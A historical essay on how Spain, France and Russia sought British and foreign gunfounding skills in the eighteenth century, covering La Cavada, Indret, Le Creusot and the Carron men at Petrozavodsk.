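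At the naval base of Ferrol in 1771, Manuel Florez compared metal from old and new guns. The old metal flattened, while the new metal broke into pieces. The base then decided to test all its guns from La Cavada, and 1,169 of them burst between April and June 1772.

A naval commission studied the furnaces that year and wrote down a standard charge of 441 pounds of ore from three named mines, 480 pounds of charcoal, and 94 pounds of scrap iron, washed slag and limestone. The guns improved in 1773, perhaps partly because of this. But the army's managers soon went back to experimenting, and a later report complained that there was "no order in the charges". The foundry's last three campaigns under the army were useless.

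A written recipe for the furnace charge also didn't fully describe how the men loaded it. The technicians calculated the proportions by weight, but the men at the top of the furnace measured by the trough and the shovelful. Bartolomé Marcos and Díaz García say that only the master loaders knew exactly how much to put in, and when. A founder named Lombó left a notebook listing the operations day by day, so some of this knowledge could be written down. A reader would still have had to learn how full a shovelful was, and what to do when the ore was wetter or poorer than usual.

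Meanwhile, the navy needed guns, and in 1773 it turned to Carron, the Scottish company whose guns had often burst in British service. Carron sent it 4,498 guns between 1775 and 1778. The navy was still interested in the method. According to Zientzia.eus' *Juan José Elhuyar spy*, the navy minister, Pedro González de Castejón, worried that Carron's guns were better than Spain's own. In early 1777 he wrote secretly to a naval officer in Bilbao about sending men to Carron.

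In 1781, when Spain was at war with Britain and no longer getting guns from Scotland, the government gave the foundry to the navy. The navy immediately returned to Villacastel's method, casting the guns hollow in sand moulds and no longer turning them. It sent Richters to Cádiz and replaced him with Luis Bernó, the second master founder, who had worked his way up at the foundry. Bernó was to approve all the casting materials and choose his own workmen. An army officer who had run the foundry for years had said it was impossible to make good guns there, but the navy was making them again within two years.

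The proof results below come from Alcalá-Zamora y Queipo de Llano, who warns that the army-period figures are approximate because the documents conflict.

| Guns | Number tested | Number passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Cavada and Liérganes under the army, 1764–81 | over 6,000 | about 3,700 | about 60% |
| Carron guns bought by Spain, 1775–78 | 4,498 | 3,132 | 70% |
| La Cavada and Liérganes under the navy, 1783–84 | 958 | 784 | 82% |

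The army's record looks less bad next to Carron's. Alcalá-Zamora y Queipo de Llano thinks the Spanish tests were too strict, since Carron lost money on every rejected gun and so had no reason to send bad ones. If he is right, some of the army's rejected guns were probably good enough to use. But strict tests would not explain the collapse after 1768, or why the new metal was so brittle.

The navy's record wasn't perfect either. In 1784 the army's artillery officers tested five of its guns at Segovia and said they had the same defects as before. The officers may have wanted revenge, but one 24-pounder did burst at its fourteenth shot. In 1786, 88 per cent of the new guns failed, even though the navy wasn't casting them solid. Alcalá-Zamora y Queipo de Llano blames the ore. It was the last failure on that scale, and output held up well until 1793.

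### The technique, the iron or the army

Historians mostly blame the army for the foundry's problems. Alcalá-Zamora y Queipo de Llano attributes much of the fault to the army's administration and technical direction. The treasury made things worse by keeping the foundry's budget at the same level for thirty years while costs rose, and it sent no money at all between August 1779 and June 1781. In *War contracting and artillery production in Spain* (2018), González Enciso adds that the state monopoly of the 1760s did not bring significant technological change.

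Contemporaries were more inclined to blame the men at the furnaces. A report prepared for the Count of Aranda, a leading politician, attributed the decline to the "malice" or "ignorance" of people who had not properly learned the old founders' method. It also described Richters as a good mechanic with little practical skill at casting. The foundry's commander had once remarked that the foundry did at least as well when Richters was away for a whole summer.

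The accusation of malice may refer to the Walloon families. They had a motive, having lost authority to better-paid newcomers, and some historians have suspected them of working slowly or even of sabotage, though there seems to be no direct evidence for this. Their guns might also have failed simply because the work was new to them and the director kept changing his instructions.

The iron was a problem under every management. Setién and Díez-Aja found that slag from near the furnaces at Liérganes was about 39 per cent iron, whereas slag from other European charcoal furnaces of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries contained between 2.5 and 15 per cent. The results also varied greatly from piece to piece, so the founders probably never had full control of the furnace. Because the samples are undated, they cannot explain the failures of any particular year, but they suggest that these furnaces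 needed careful handling even in good times.

Solid casting probably made this weakness more serious, because it needed iron soft enough to drill but strong enough to survive proof firing. The most likely explanation is that the new method needed more consistent iron than La Cavada could reliably make, and that the army's constant experiments made the iron even less consistent. This is hard to prove, because in 1782 the navy changed the casting method, the master founder and the management all at once. Solid casting could work in iron, since British founders adopted it successfully in the same years.

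Whatever the exact mix of causes, Spain made worse guns for a time, even though it had learned of solid casting, obtained reports on how foreigners did it and brought in some of those foreigners. Richters and the French founders were skilled but did not know the local ore or furnaces, and the men who did know them had spent their lives making guns by a different method.

### What the payrolls show

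The foundry's payrolls show in more detail who these men were. Navarro-Satrustegui (2026), in *Skill Acquisition and Career Progression in the Preindustrial Iron Industry*, collected 132,420 entries from 1764 to 1800, covering nearly 1.2 million paid working days. Each entry lists a worker's name, days worked, daily wage and total pay. Navarro-Satrustegui could reconstruct individual careers by following names from one payroll to the next, though some years are missing or incomplete and men with the same name are hard to tell apart.

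The clearest result is that the loaders, who filled the furnaces with ore and charcoal, mostly came from within the works. Of the 68 times that Navarro-Satrustegui could identify someone becoming a loader, 62 were promotions or transfers within the works, and some of the other six loaders had worked there before in unskilled jobs. Other trades took in more outsiders. When the smithy grew from 6 men to 22 in 1773 and 1774, half the new blacksmiths came from outside, as did 14 of the 16 stonemasons who worked on the foundations of a new chapel. The district had plenty of masons and some blacksmiths, but no other blast furnace where a loader could have learned the work.

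The men learned by moving from job to job. Manuel Cañive started in 1764 as a stonemason's labourer and the next year was a general labourer at one of the furnaces. By 1767 he was burying gun moulds in the casting pit and digging them out, and in 1772 he became a loader. Juan Lombó went from mason's labourer to ore roaster to loader in about a year. Some of the skills can't have taken very long to learn, at least for a man working beside others who already had them.

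The foundry had no formal apprentices until 1782 and 1783, when the navy took over. Even then, an apprenticeship was just a low-paid job that lasted one to nine years, until a better one came free. Navarro-Satrustegui traced 59 apprentices, of whom 31 became skilled workers. Those who had already worked at the foundry were promoted after an average of 2.2 years, and the others after 3.8.

The navy may have introduced apprentices to weaken the old families' control of the furnaces. If so, it didn't work. Descendants of the seventeenth-century Walloons still made up most of the skilled furnace workers in 1799. The navy's regulations of 1783 left the workmen alone to do their jobs, on the grounds that the work needed "a professional intelligence subject to practice".

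Pay is harder to interpret, because a high wage isn't proof of skill. In January 1770 a master founder earned between 5.5 and 17 reales a day, a loader 4.5 and a labourer 4. The masters decided when to cast and answered for everyone else's work, so their higher pay was partly for responsibility. It may also have been partly to attract foreigners. At another royal foundry, a French workman who had come at the king's request earned 16 reales a day. When that foundry closed and he moved to Seville, he got 7, like everyone else. The January 1770 wages also date from the middle of La Cavada's worst years, when high pay is especially weak evidence of skill.

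The loaders' wage, only half a real above a labourer's, supports the same conclusion. The foundry could hardly have bought a loader's knowledge anywhere else in Spain, but he couldn't easily sell it to anyone else either, so his low pay doesn't mean that he was easy to replace. Hiring from within, together with the trouble of the 1760s and 1770s, suggests that much of the foundry's method lay in the habits of a few dozen men at the furnaces and in the moulding shop. On its own, hiring from within wouldn't prove that their skills were rare, since the Walloon families may simply have been looking after their sons and nephews.

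The foundry stopped work during the Napoleonic invasion, and many of the workers left to find other jobs or to beg. In 1814 six of those who remained wrote to the navy minister, warning that no young man could learn anything while the furnaces were cold. They added that they might all be dead by the time the government wanted guns again, and it would then have to send abroad for experts, as Curtius and de Bande had done 192 years earlier.

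The government tried anyway, but a campaign in 1819 produced only 60 guns, of middling quality. The last campaign, in 1826, produced white iron so hard that one gun took 153 days to bore, compared with four or five in earlier times. By then the works was also short of charcoal and money, so lost skill was not the only cause. That August a government inspector complained that the remaining workmen were purely practical men who had learned by rote what people knew a hundred years before.

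## France and the Wilkinson method at Indret and Le Creusot

France also paid for foreign, mostly British, methods of making guns, as it did in many other industries. By the middle of the eighteenth century, French officials who heard of a British invention usually tried to obtain it secretly before asking whether French craftsmen could work it out. They were especially interested in trades in which the British had learned to use coal, such as steel and plate glass. In the 1770s the French navy sought British gunfounding methods in much the same way.

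### Recruiters, inspectors and the British laws

John Law, a Scottish financier who rose to run France's finances, was an early recruiter of British craftsmen. In 1718 and 1719 he brought over a large number of them, including watchmakers and metalworkers, and set them up in workshops. Most of the workshops closed soon after he fell from power in 1720, and many of the men went home.

Parliament had already made it a crime, in an Act of 1719, to entice a British artisan to practise or teach his trade abroad, with a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison for a first offence. An artisan already abroad had six months to return after a British official warned him. If he stayed, he lost his property in Britain and his right to inherit there, and became an alien in law. In 1750 Parliament raised the fine to £500 for each man enticed and the prison term to a year. It also banned the export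 of tools for the wool and silk trades in 1750, for cotton and linen in 1774, and for iron and steel only in 1785.

The French government kept recruiting. John Holker, a Manchester cloth finisher, had fought for the Stuarts in the rising of 1745, escaped from prison and settled in France. In the early 1750s he secretly went back to hire textile workers, and with government help he set up a works at Rouen where they could train French workers. In 1755 the government made him an inspector-general of manufactures to bring in more foreign methods.

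The French government sent Gabriel Jars, a mining engineer, to visit mines and ironworks in central Europe, Britain and Scandinavia between 1757 and 1767. He recruited no one but wrote detailed accounts of what he saw, including how the British made coke and smelted iron with it. In 1769 he tried smelting with coke at the de Wendel family's ironworks at Hayange in Lorraine. Leon Griveau, in an article translated in Broseley Local History Society's *Journal No. 27* (2005), calls this the first successful attempt in France to run a blast furnace on coal. Jars died later that year, and no French works built for coke smelting poured any iron until 1785.

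The British laws did little to stop any of this. They were a danger to a recruiter while he was in Britain, but an artisan who had reached France risked nothing until an official delivered a warning, and little after that if he owned nothing in Britain. Some manufacturers were also open with visitors. Spartacus Educational's *John Wilkinson* quotes François de La Rochefoucauld, a French nobleman who arrived at one of Wilkinson's ironworks in 1785 with a letter of introduction. He wrote that Wilkinson's agent "showed us everything they were doing".

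The British government was inconsistent, and issued passports for steam engines to go to France while the two countries were at war. The laws probably made skilled men more expensive to hire, since they would want extra pay for the risk. But a foreign state willing to pay could still recruit them, as Russia did in 1786 with the manager of the Carron ironworks.

### A contract with William Wilkinson

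Battles with the British had shown the French navy that it needed better guns. *Une machine à vapeur pour la forerie de canons d'Indret* (Naegel 2009) attributes the British advantage mainly to two practices, smelting with coke and remelting the iron before casting it. British founders were also about to adopt solid casting. In 1774 John Wilkinson patented a machine for boring iron guns from the solid, which rotated the gun instead of the boring bar. (Naegel dates the patent to 1769, apparently confusing it with James Watt's first steam-engine patent.) The trials that persuaded the Board of Ordnance to require solid casting also took place in 1774. Wilkinson lost the patent in 1779, after the Royal Navy attacked it as a monopoly.

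Founders already bored bronze guns from solid castings, and according to *John Wilkinson (industrialist)*, Wilkinson's innovation was to do the same with large iron guns. This was new only in Britain, since Maritz had tried it in France and Richters was trying it at La Cavada, both with poor results. The French therefore did not need to steal the idea of solid casting, but they lacked a way to make solid-cast iron guns that reliably passed their tests.

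In 1775 Marchant de la Houlière, a semi-retired French brigadier, visited John Wilkinson's New Willey works in Shropshire. Bonnet (2013) explains in *William Wilkinson and the casting of guns for the French navy, 1774-1795* that de la Houlière had gone to Britain to learn how to refine iron with coal, but came back with a partner and a business plan to build a British-style foundry that would melt down old guns and cast new ones. He wanted John Wilkinson to run it. According to Grace's Guide's *William Wilkinson (1744-1808)*, John could not go and suggested his younger brother William, who first visited France within weeks.

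William was a good choice. He had learned the trade at Bersham, the family's works in north Wales, and had gone on to manage it. Frank Dawson, in Broseley Local History Society's *Journal No. 26* (2004), says William had helped his brother perfect much of its technology. He knew the boring machine and the air furnaces, and had details of Watt's new steam engine. The French could have learned how the boring machine worked from the patent, but they were paying for William's experience of running a foundry where everything worked together.

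De la Houlière needed more than a year to persuade the authorities. Bonnet mentions technological, economic and nationalistic objections. The navy ran its own trials, in which founders melted old and new iron together, cast a few guns and tested them. The navy minister, Antoine de Sartine, then signed a contract.

The sources give different figures for William Wilkinson's pay. Dawson gives 120,000 livres (nearly £5,000) for two years' work, plus 1,000 livres a month for living expenses and exemption from French taxes. Naegel and Grace's Guide put the salary at 12,000 livres a year (about £500), later rising to 50,000. The lower starting figure is more likely, because Dawson's amounts to 60,000 livres a year, which would make the later salary a cut. Even £500 a year was ten times William's salary at Bersham, where he earned £50 plus house and board.

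William also kept the right to go home if the British government demanded it or if his brother died, provided he sent a substitute. Dawson thinks this was meant to protect the family business if war broke out. It would also have let him obey a summons home under the Act of 1719. A man who ignored one could lose his British property and anything he stood to inherit. There is no sign that a summons ever came, even after France entered the American war in 1778. Dawson suggests that the government may have found William useful as a source of information on the enemy.

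### The foundry at Indret

The navy built its foundry at Indret, then an island in the Loire below Nantes. The site was discreet because it was fairly hard to reach. Wilkinson looked at several other sites first. When he moved to Indret on 9 June 1777, it had no foundry or boring mill.

His biggest difficulty was power. Boring a solid gun took a strong, steady drive, a requirement that had put the Wealden founders out of business. The plan at Indret was to build a tide mill. A basin on one arm of the Loire would fill at high tide, and at low tide the water would run out past wheels that turned the boring machines. Two engineers, first Magin and then Pierre Toufaire, directed construction. In June 1778 Jean-Rodolphe Perronet, an engineer Sartine had sent to inspect the site, reported that Toufaire hoped to have the mill boring ten or twelve hours a day by the end of October. Sartine grudgingly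 allowed a horse-driven mill as a stopgap.

On 15 August 1778 the navy's commissioner at Nantes wrote that he had watched the men cast and bore a six-pounder, the smallest size in the foundry's range. Regular work began early in 1779, about twenty months after Wilkinson's arrival. This was later than the navy had planned but faster than at Liérganes, which had needed about eighteen years.

Naegel blames the delays on clashes of temperament and on technical disagreements. The commissioners at Nantes spent much of their time trying to settle these quarrels. Naegel adds that French naval officers did everything they could to make the project fail, partly because they preferred the charcoal iron they were used to. Dawson is more flattering and describes Wilkinson building the foundry in a "sure and measured way", in close co-operation with Toufaire. Naegel's version is probably more accurate,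 since it draws on the letters between Nantes and the minister. But Wilkinson and Toufaire must have got on reasonably well, because they worked together again at Le Creusot.

### De Wendel's inspection

By 1779 Sartine thought the results were not good enough, and he feared that Wilkinson would return to England before revealing all his secrets. On the advice of Gribeauval, the head of the French artillery, he sent Ignace de Wendel to spy on the foundry, which the French government owned and was paying for. De Wendel was an artillery officer from the family that owned the works at Hayange, where Jars had made his trial ten years earlier. He carried only a letter of recommendation from Gribeauval, so that he could ask questions without making anyone suspicious.

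The navy already had the buildings and the machines, and Toufaire had helped to build them, yet Sartine did not think that this was enough to carry on without Wilkinson. His fear doesn't show what kind of knowledge was missing, and he may not have known himself. Most of the method may have been know-how that Wilkinson couldn't easily have written down. But some of his secrets, such as his mixtures of iron, may have been things that he could easily have written down and chose to keep to himself for as long as they were worth money.

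He also dealt with the problem by raising Wilkinson's pay. The new contract, which he signed on 29 May 1779, increased it from 12,000 livres a year to 50,000 (just over £2,000), and Wilkinson stayed.

De Wendel concluded that the iron was at fault. Indret had air furnaces but no blast furnace, so it could only melt iron sent from elsewhere, mostly old guns and French charcoal iron. Mixing irons could not help much unless some of them were good. He recommended building blast furnaces that burned coke, as the British did.

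He was probably right about the iron, but coke was not the only remedy. The Swedes did very well with charcoal, and Carron's early coke-iron guns had been a failure. France also had a good source of charcoal iron. According to Conturie's *Histoire de la Fonderie nationale de Ruelle*, the navy's other foundry, at Ruelle near Angoulême, used iron and ore mainly from the Périgord, which contained manganese and almost no phosphorus. The stronger argument for coke was that wood was getting scarce and expensive, and a navy at war needed a great deal of iron.

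Sartine had taken his technical advice from De Wendel, who made his living from blast furnaces and so had a personal interest in the answer. Within about a year of his inspection, De Wendel had offered to run Indret and had asked for the right to cast there for private customers as well as for the navy. He took over at the end of 1780 on a fifteen-year lease, and the king later appointed him royal commissioner for the new ironworks. This does not mean that his diagnosis was wrong.

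### Coke at Le Creusot

De Wendel and Wilkinson looked for a site together and chose Montcenis in Burgundy, next to the hamlet of Le Creusot. It had a working coal mine, iron ore, several forges and two blast furnaces, but since 1775 three companies in succession had tried to make iron there and failed.

Wilkinson's signed survey of the site, dated 16 October 1781, survives. Dawson describes it as a catalogue of requirements, in order, with cost estimates. It covers the ores, the clay for bricks, the timber, and the labour and buildings for each stage. Wilkinson explained how to test the local coal for coking and told the managers to build up a stock of coke before they lit the furnaces. He also described a recent British practice of adding slag from the forges to the ore, which improved both the yield and the quality of the iron. He advised securing the slag early, because the local forge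 masters would raise the price once they saw what it was for.

This written design was about as good as any that a foreign state got from a British ironmaster, and the person who provided it was also responsible for supplying the equipment and training the workers. A plaque of 1782 announced the first foundry in France built to smelt iron ore with coke, "following the method brought from England". Even so, the foundry produced its first coke iron only at the end of 1785, more than four years after the survey.

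Wilkinson was away for most of that time. Griveau estimates that he spent only nine or ten months at Montcenis during his three-year contract, and thinks he stopped working there nearer 1783 than 1785. De Wendel signed the journal of the first lighting, which does not mention Wilkinson. Dawson says Wilkinson managed Le Creusot for 72,000 livres a year until 1789, and puts his total French salary at almost £30,000. Dawson's account is hard to reconcile with Griveau's evidence or with a letter of May 1787, in which Wilkinson wrote from Birmingham that he had decided to have no business interests with the company.

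That letter and another of 1789 went to Martin, an innkeeper near Montcenis who managed a furnace for the company. They are the closest thing to a technical report on Le Creusot after Wilkinson had left. Watt had recently visited the works and told Wilkinson that the firebox was badly assembled, the blowing engine badly maintained and its valves faulty. Wilkinson was not surprised that the furnace linings kept burning out, and wrote that they always would until the men learned to smelt the ore with a suitable mixture, "of which there is no lack in the area". Two years later he complained that nobody was in charge of the work.

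He was not a neutral witness. He had fallen out with de Wendel, the Wilkinsons now regarded Le Creusot as a competitor, and he made a point of praising his own installations and offering his help. But he and Watt knew what a properly run furnace looked like, and their complaints are specific, nearly all about upkeep and judgement. The French had the right equipment and raw materials, and a survey setting out what to do first, but they struggled to keep it all working from day to day.

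Money was at least as serious a problem. From October 1787 to October 1788 the works made only half of what it could have, which Griveau explains mostly by its finances. One of its biggest customers, the Paris water company, was in trouble, and the works could not pay its contractors. In 1787 it had also lost Calonne, its protector in the government, and then two of its main backers, one to prison and one to bankruptcy. A trade treaty of 1786 had let in more British iron. Better furnacemen would not have solved any of these problems, so the low output is weak evidence about skill.

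France hired Wilkinson to bring in British methods, and he went home knowing more about French ironmaking than almost anyone in Britain. In February 1787 he drew up an inventory of French ironworks, with the tonnage and type of iron each made. In his letters to Martin, he asked about new processes, the number of furnaces in blast, the products and the failures, and how former colleagues were getting on. Griveau remarks that we would readily call this questioning industrial espionage.

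### Steam at Indret

Once the iron supply improved, Indret could cast guns faster than it could bore them, and at times unbored guns piled up on the island. The tide mill could drive only four boring tools at once, and the basin was silting up. By 1785 there was too little water even for those four, and Naegel doubts that there had ever been enough. The foundry had kept its horse mill, which could drive another six.

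Jacques-Constantin Périer, an engineer and businessman, supplied the steam engine that was needed. In 1779 he had bought the main parts and the plans of a Watt engine to pump water from the Seine for Paris. That engine was running by August 1781. By then he seems to have thought he could do without British help, since he had refused to let a specialist mechanic named Vickers land at Honfleur to erect it. But in March 1780, while the engine was still unfinished, he visited Indret. Naegel thinks he may have wanted William Wilkinson's advice on assembling it.

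Périer then began building copies of Watt's engine at his workshops in Paris without paying for a licence. He still needed cylinders from John Wilkinson, who had the machinery to bore large ones accurately. Wilkinson was happy to supply him for several years, although Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton also depended on Wilkinson for their cylinders.

In March 1786 Périer's company, which was running Indret by then, offered to install an engine there, and Périer built it himself. Naegel notes that this would probably be an illegal conflict of interest today. He writes in his summary that the engine was working by the end of 1787, but the builders only started on the new boring shop in September of that year, and the official acceptance is dated 25 November 1788. The engine drove seven more boring tools.

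The engine was already out of date. It used Watt's sun-and-planet gear, patented in the early 1780s, to turn up-and-down motion into rotation, but steam pushed the piston in only one direction. Watt had developed an engine in which steam pushed the piston in both directions in 1783. Périer learned of this only in 1789, when the Spanish engineer Agustín de Betancourt went to England to spy for him. Naegel says that Périer's copies were always one innovation behind Watt's workshop. Périer could copy an engine well enough to sell it, but he lacked the experience that led Watt to the next one.

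### What France had by 1790

France had gained two large works. When the English writer Arthur Young visited Indret in 1788, the tide wheels were turning four boring tools and the steam engine was in place. The next August he found 500 to 600 men at Le Creusot, not counting the colliers. The works had five steam engines for blowing the furnaces and boring guns, and a sixth was being built.

The quality of the guns is much harder to judge. Naegel gives no totals for guns cast at Indret and no proof results, so the best comparison is with guns made by the same method in Britain. John Wilkinson used agents to hide from the Board how many guns he was casting, but Brown has pieced together much of his record for 1780 and 1781, when production at Indret was picking up. One firm of agents offered 865 of his guns, and the Board at first rejected 83, though many of these later passed a harsher test.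 Another agent offered 169, and the Board rejected one. The initial failure rate for the two together was about 8 per cent, a little worse than that of the best British founders.

Indret may have done nearly as well under William, or much worse. The British figures are consistent with either, because David Tanner also cast his guns solid and had most of them rejected. The little evidence from Indret suggests an uneven start. Sartine was unhappy with the results in 1779, but later demand for more boring tools implies that the navy found enough of the guns worth finishing.

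The Maritz family had cast guns solid and bored them before Wilkinson arrived, so the claim Young recorded, that the French had known nothing about this method until then, is wrong. Wilkinson probably contributed by combining solid casting with remelting in air furnaces, which La Cavada had not done.

People in Montcenis told Young that Wilkinson had taught them to bore cannon in order to give liberty to America. The Dictionary of Welsh Biography's *WILKINSON, JOHN (1728-1808), 'father of the iron trade'* reports similar gossip in Wales. Indret can have helped the Americans only modestly, since it began regular work a year after France joined the war and then had trouble with its iron for some time. Le Creusot's furnaces did not help at all, because they poured their first coke iron two years after the peace. *A Visit To The Creusot Works Continued* says that the foundry supported itself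 by casting cannon while the war lasted, which can only mean the wars that began in 1792.

The British method also did not displace the older French ones. Ruelle became the navy's main gun foundry and was still making guns in 1940. Indret had been given the better technology but had a worse site, and in 1827 it stopped making guns and turned to marine steam engines. Conturie credits Ruelle's success partly to its ore and partly to its river, which supplied about 270 horsepower and seldom varied much.

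Coke smelting made even less progress. *Négociants en fers et forges à l'anglaise* (2008) concludes that it had hardly spread in France thirty years after Le Creusot's first pour. Charcoal furnaces were small, scattered and already paid for, while a works on the British model needed coal, steam engines and a lot of capital in one place. The company that combined Indret and Le Creusot in 1787 had issued shares worth 10 million livres but still ran into trouble. Around 1814, French engineers were still crossing to Britain to learn how its ironworks operated.

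## Russia and the men of the Carron ironworks

In the 1780s Russia got its British gunfounding technology from the Carron ironworks in Scotland. It took finished guns, patterns, plans, machinery, the manager of the works and about a dozen of his men, which was more at once than France had taken from William Wilkinson. Carron itself had started in much the same way a generation earlier, by taking from England.

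### The "English Foundry"

When Carron opened in 1759, hardly anyone in the district knew how to build or run a large ironworks, and even the firebricks came from England. Bailey's *The Export of Industrial Technology to Eastern Europe from Carron* describes how two of the founding partners, Roebuck and Garbett, searched England for experienced men to hire away. They took William Downing, a carpenter and bellows maker, from a foundry in the Midlands. They told him and a colleague to bring only two of their workmen, because they wanted to train Scots. When a third partner's family complained about hiring Englishmen, Garbett answered that any other course would be folly. But he hoped that once the Englishmen had built one furnace, "we shall be able to build another without them".

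Carron's furnacemen came from around Coalbrookdale in Shropshire, where ironmasters had pioneered the use of coke. Robert Hawkins came from the Wilkinsons' works at Bersham. Carron offered him £100, as much as its own manager earned, to teach Scots to bore cylinders for steam engines. The company also sent men back to English foundries to inspect and copy the machinery, and it hired fathers together with their sons so that the fathers could pass on their skills. For a while local people called the works the English Foundry.

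Carron hired experts and copied English machines, but its early guns still burst so often that the British government withdrew them. The company may have hired the wrong experts. The Coalbrookdale men knew how to use coke and Hawkins knew how to bore a cylinder, but Bailey mentions no gunfounders from the Weald.

Carron's guns did improve. By the late 1770s most of those it sold to Spain passed proof testing there, and *British Gunfounding after the Weald* lists the company among the Board of Ordnance's suppliers again in the 1790s. Charles Gascoigne, who joined in the mid-1760s and managed the works from 1769, was at the company for most of the recovery.

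### The works at Petrozavodsk

In 1703, seventy years after Winius set up the ironworks near Tula, Peter the Great built a gun foundry at Petrozavodsk, on Lake Onega in north-west Russia, during his war with Sweden. Its best-known manager, a foreigner named de Gennin, searched for the right mixture of ores for casting guns and built a water-driven machine to bore them. He left for the Urals in 1722, when the war was over and the state needed fewer guns. According to Voennaya Entsiklopediya's *The Aleksandrovsk Works; A Russian Armaments Factory* (1911), the government closed the foundry in 1732 and moved the armourers elsewhere.

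Алексеев (2021), in *Олонецкие горные заводы как центр военного производства в отечественной историографии*, reviews two centuries of Russian writing on the Olonets works. He reports that attempts to revive gunfounding there in the 1760s, thirty years after it had stopped, failed because the works had lost its skilled men and their experience.

In 1772, during a war with Turkey, Catherine II ordered a new foundry at Petrozavodsk, the Aleksandrovsk works, which the mining official Anikita Yartsov built. It never supplied the navy with enough good guns. Оболонская (2019), in *История российских пушечных заводов в экспонатах Горного музея*, attributes this to a shortage of money and qualified staff. The historian A. M. Pashkov, whose work Алексеев discusses, adds that Yartsov had no experience with the local ore, which came from lake beds. By 1786 the works had been struggling for about twelve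 years, which gave the court a fair reason to look abroad, though some Soviet historians preferred to blame the court for admiring foreigners and neglecting Russian talent.

### From guns to plans

Carron's dealings with Russia began in 1773, when Sir Charles Knowles, a British admiral in Russian service, ordered guns and a steam engine to pump out the dry docks at Kronstadt, the naval base near St Petersburg. The engineer John Smeaton designed the engine. Carron sent it out the next year with ten craftsmen and a chief engineer, who were to install it and teach the Russians to run it. The company also sent coal. The chief engineer and a blacksmith stayed in Russia for good.

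In 1782 Catherine asked another officer, Samuel Greig, to find out how to improve the Aleksandrovsk works. Greig, a Scot who had risen to admiral in the Russian navy, decided that the works needed British specialists. According to Bara's *A Loose Cannon*, Russian mechanics visited the best British foundries, including Carron. Greig also ordered 432 guns of a new, lighter design from Carron in 1784, and over the next two years Russia's imports reached 527.

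The orders gave Greig and Gascoigne a reason to keep writing to each other. After the guns, Carron shipped parts for blast furnaces, then patterns, and then plans and written instructions for casting and boring guns. By early 1786 Russia had finished guns, the patterns for moulding them and instructions for making them. No other foreign state seems to have got so complete a gun design out of Britain.

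The export was also illegal, as Parliament had banned the export of tools for the iron trade only the year before. In early 1786 the Lord Advocate, Scotland's chief law officer, called Gascoigne in to explain himself. The Lord Advocate pardoned him, partly because Gascoigne "was ignorant of the error of his ways" and partly because he had then offered the evidence against himself. His ignorance is just about believable because the ban was so new, but in April he announced that he was going to Russia to help organise its gun foundry.

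Gascoigne had good reasons to leave. A shipping company he managed had failed, and his creditors had put his estates up for sale. He had once been arrested for debt in London, and some of Carron's partners were asking questions about his transactions. Greig used three people to persuade him: his children's former tutor, Adam Armstrong; a Russian naval official studying at Edinburgh; and the Russian ambassador in London. Гольденберг (2022), in *История создания памятника К. Гаскойну в Петрозаводске*, says that it took five years to bring Gascoigne over, but four is closer if the search began with Greig's appointment.

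It is harder to see why Carron allowed its manager to go and help a customer become self-sufficient. The company agreed that he could take "such machinery as could be exported" and expected him back before winter. Bailey supposes that it hoped for a share in the Aleksandrovsk works, but it received none.

### Twelve craftsmen and a second voyage

Gascoigne sailed in May 1786 on the *Empress of all the Russias* with twelve craftsmen. Bailey lists a metallurgist, a pattern maker, a master of gun turning and two masters of gun boring among the specialists who arrived with him, as well as four masters of processes that Bailey cannot identify. Armstrong came as assistant and interpreter. Gascoigne therefore had people for most of the steps from making the pattern to boring the gun.

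Gascoigne also took machinery, British coal, clay and stone for furnace hearths. Pashkov thinks these familiar materials were an important part of his success. This is reasonable, because a furnaceman's judgement depends on knowing how his materials behave, and Gascoigne's men would already have had to learn about the Russian ore.

The ship went back to Carron for more men, but this time they were discovered. On 9 September the *Edinburgh Evening Courant* reported that craftsmen had been found on board, taken ashore and jailed, and that another vessel was about to leave for Russia with firebricks. The authorities soon released the workmen. They charged the captain, Andrew Strathearn, and two other men with enticing craftsmen abroad, but all three failed to appear, and the court outlawed them.

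The British laws gave Gascoigne some trouble, though they had given William Wilkinson no visible trouble in France. In a letter to Greig, Gascoigne complained that people in Scotland were "outrageous" against him and the company, and were watching so closely that he could not get some of the workers and instruments he needed. He suggested that the Empress order some guns from Carron, so that the public would see ordinary trade and pay less attention to the rest. The orders continued. In 1787 the company refused to have any further part in gunmaking in Russia, but said it would gladly fill any other orders from the Russian court.

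Men also kept coming. Gascoigne thought the Russian workmen unreliable and pressed Greig for more British ones. He wrote that his method at Carron for anything new had been to "engage the best workmen that could be procured for money", and that it had never failed. A Mr Barlow left Carron secretly and became Gascoigne's principal furnaceman. By then the Scots had built themselves a street in Petrozavodsk, and their families were joining them.

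Gascoigne did not go home that winter, giving the ice as his excuse, and negotiated a salary instead. By 1789 he was earning £2,500 a year, plus a right to half of whatever he saved on production costs, while his replacement at Carron earned £700. Wilkinson's salary in France had peaked at just over £2,000. Gascoigne must have been paid more than his successor partly for his skill and partly for living in Petrozavodsk. But he was also in a strong position to bargain, since the works was only partly rebuilt and he kept its accounts in English. Goldenberg, who runs the national museum in Petrozavodsk and campaigned for a monument to Gascoigne, admits that Gascoigne never learned Russian.

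### James Baird's letter

The best evidence of what the Scots achieved is a letter of May 1790 from James Baird, who had worked at Carron, to John Rennie, an engineer in London. Baird's younger brother Charles had gone out with Gascoigne at 19 as the master of gun turning and then taken charge of the blast furnaces. James followed in October 1787 to build the boring mill. Bailey prints the letter in full, and the comparison below comes from it.

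| | August 1786 | Early 1790 |
|---|---|---|
| Blast furnaces | 4 of an old design, with wooden bellows | 4, and a small one for trials, with 2 blowing machines |
| Air furnaces for guns | None mentioned | 7 |
| Boring machines | 4, each with its own small water wheel | 10, all driven by one wheel |
| Guns | About 1 a week sent to proof | 260 bored in the second half of 1789, or 10 a week |
| Results | Few stood proof, and half of those were full of holes | All but 7 stood proof |

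Output had risen tenfold, and 97 per cent of the guns had passed, compared with about 95 per cent for the best British founders of 1780 and 1781. Most of the new guns were large 36-, 30- and 18-pounders, the kind that had given Tanner so much trouble. All but four had bores straight enough for a close-fitting iron cylinder three feet long to slide from muzzle to breech.

Baird plainly enjoyed telling Rennie this. He wrote that boring was his hobby horse and called his mill the most complete in Europe. He was also about to ask for introductions for one of his brothers, so he had a reason to impress Rennie. He had not seen the works in August 1786, because he arrived fourteen months later. His account of how bad things had been must have come largely from Gascoigne and Charles, who had good reason to make it sound terrible. He did pass on, without much conviction, the Russians' claim that they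 had once cast 100 guns a year.

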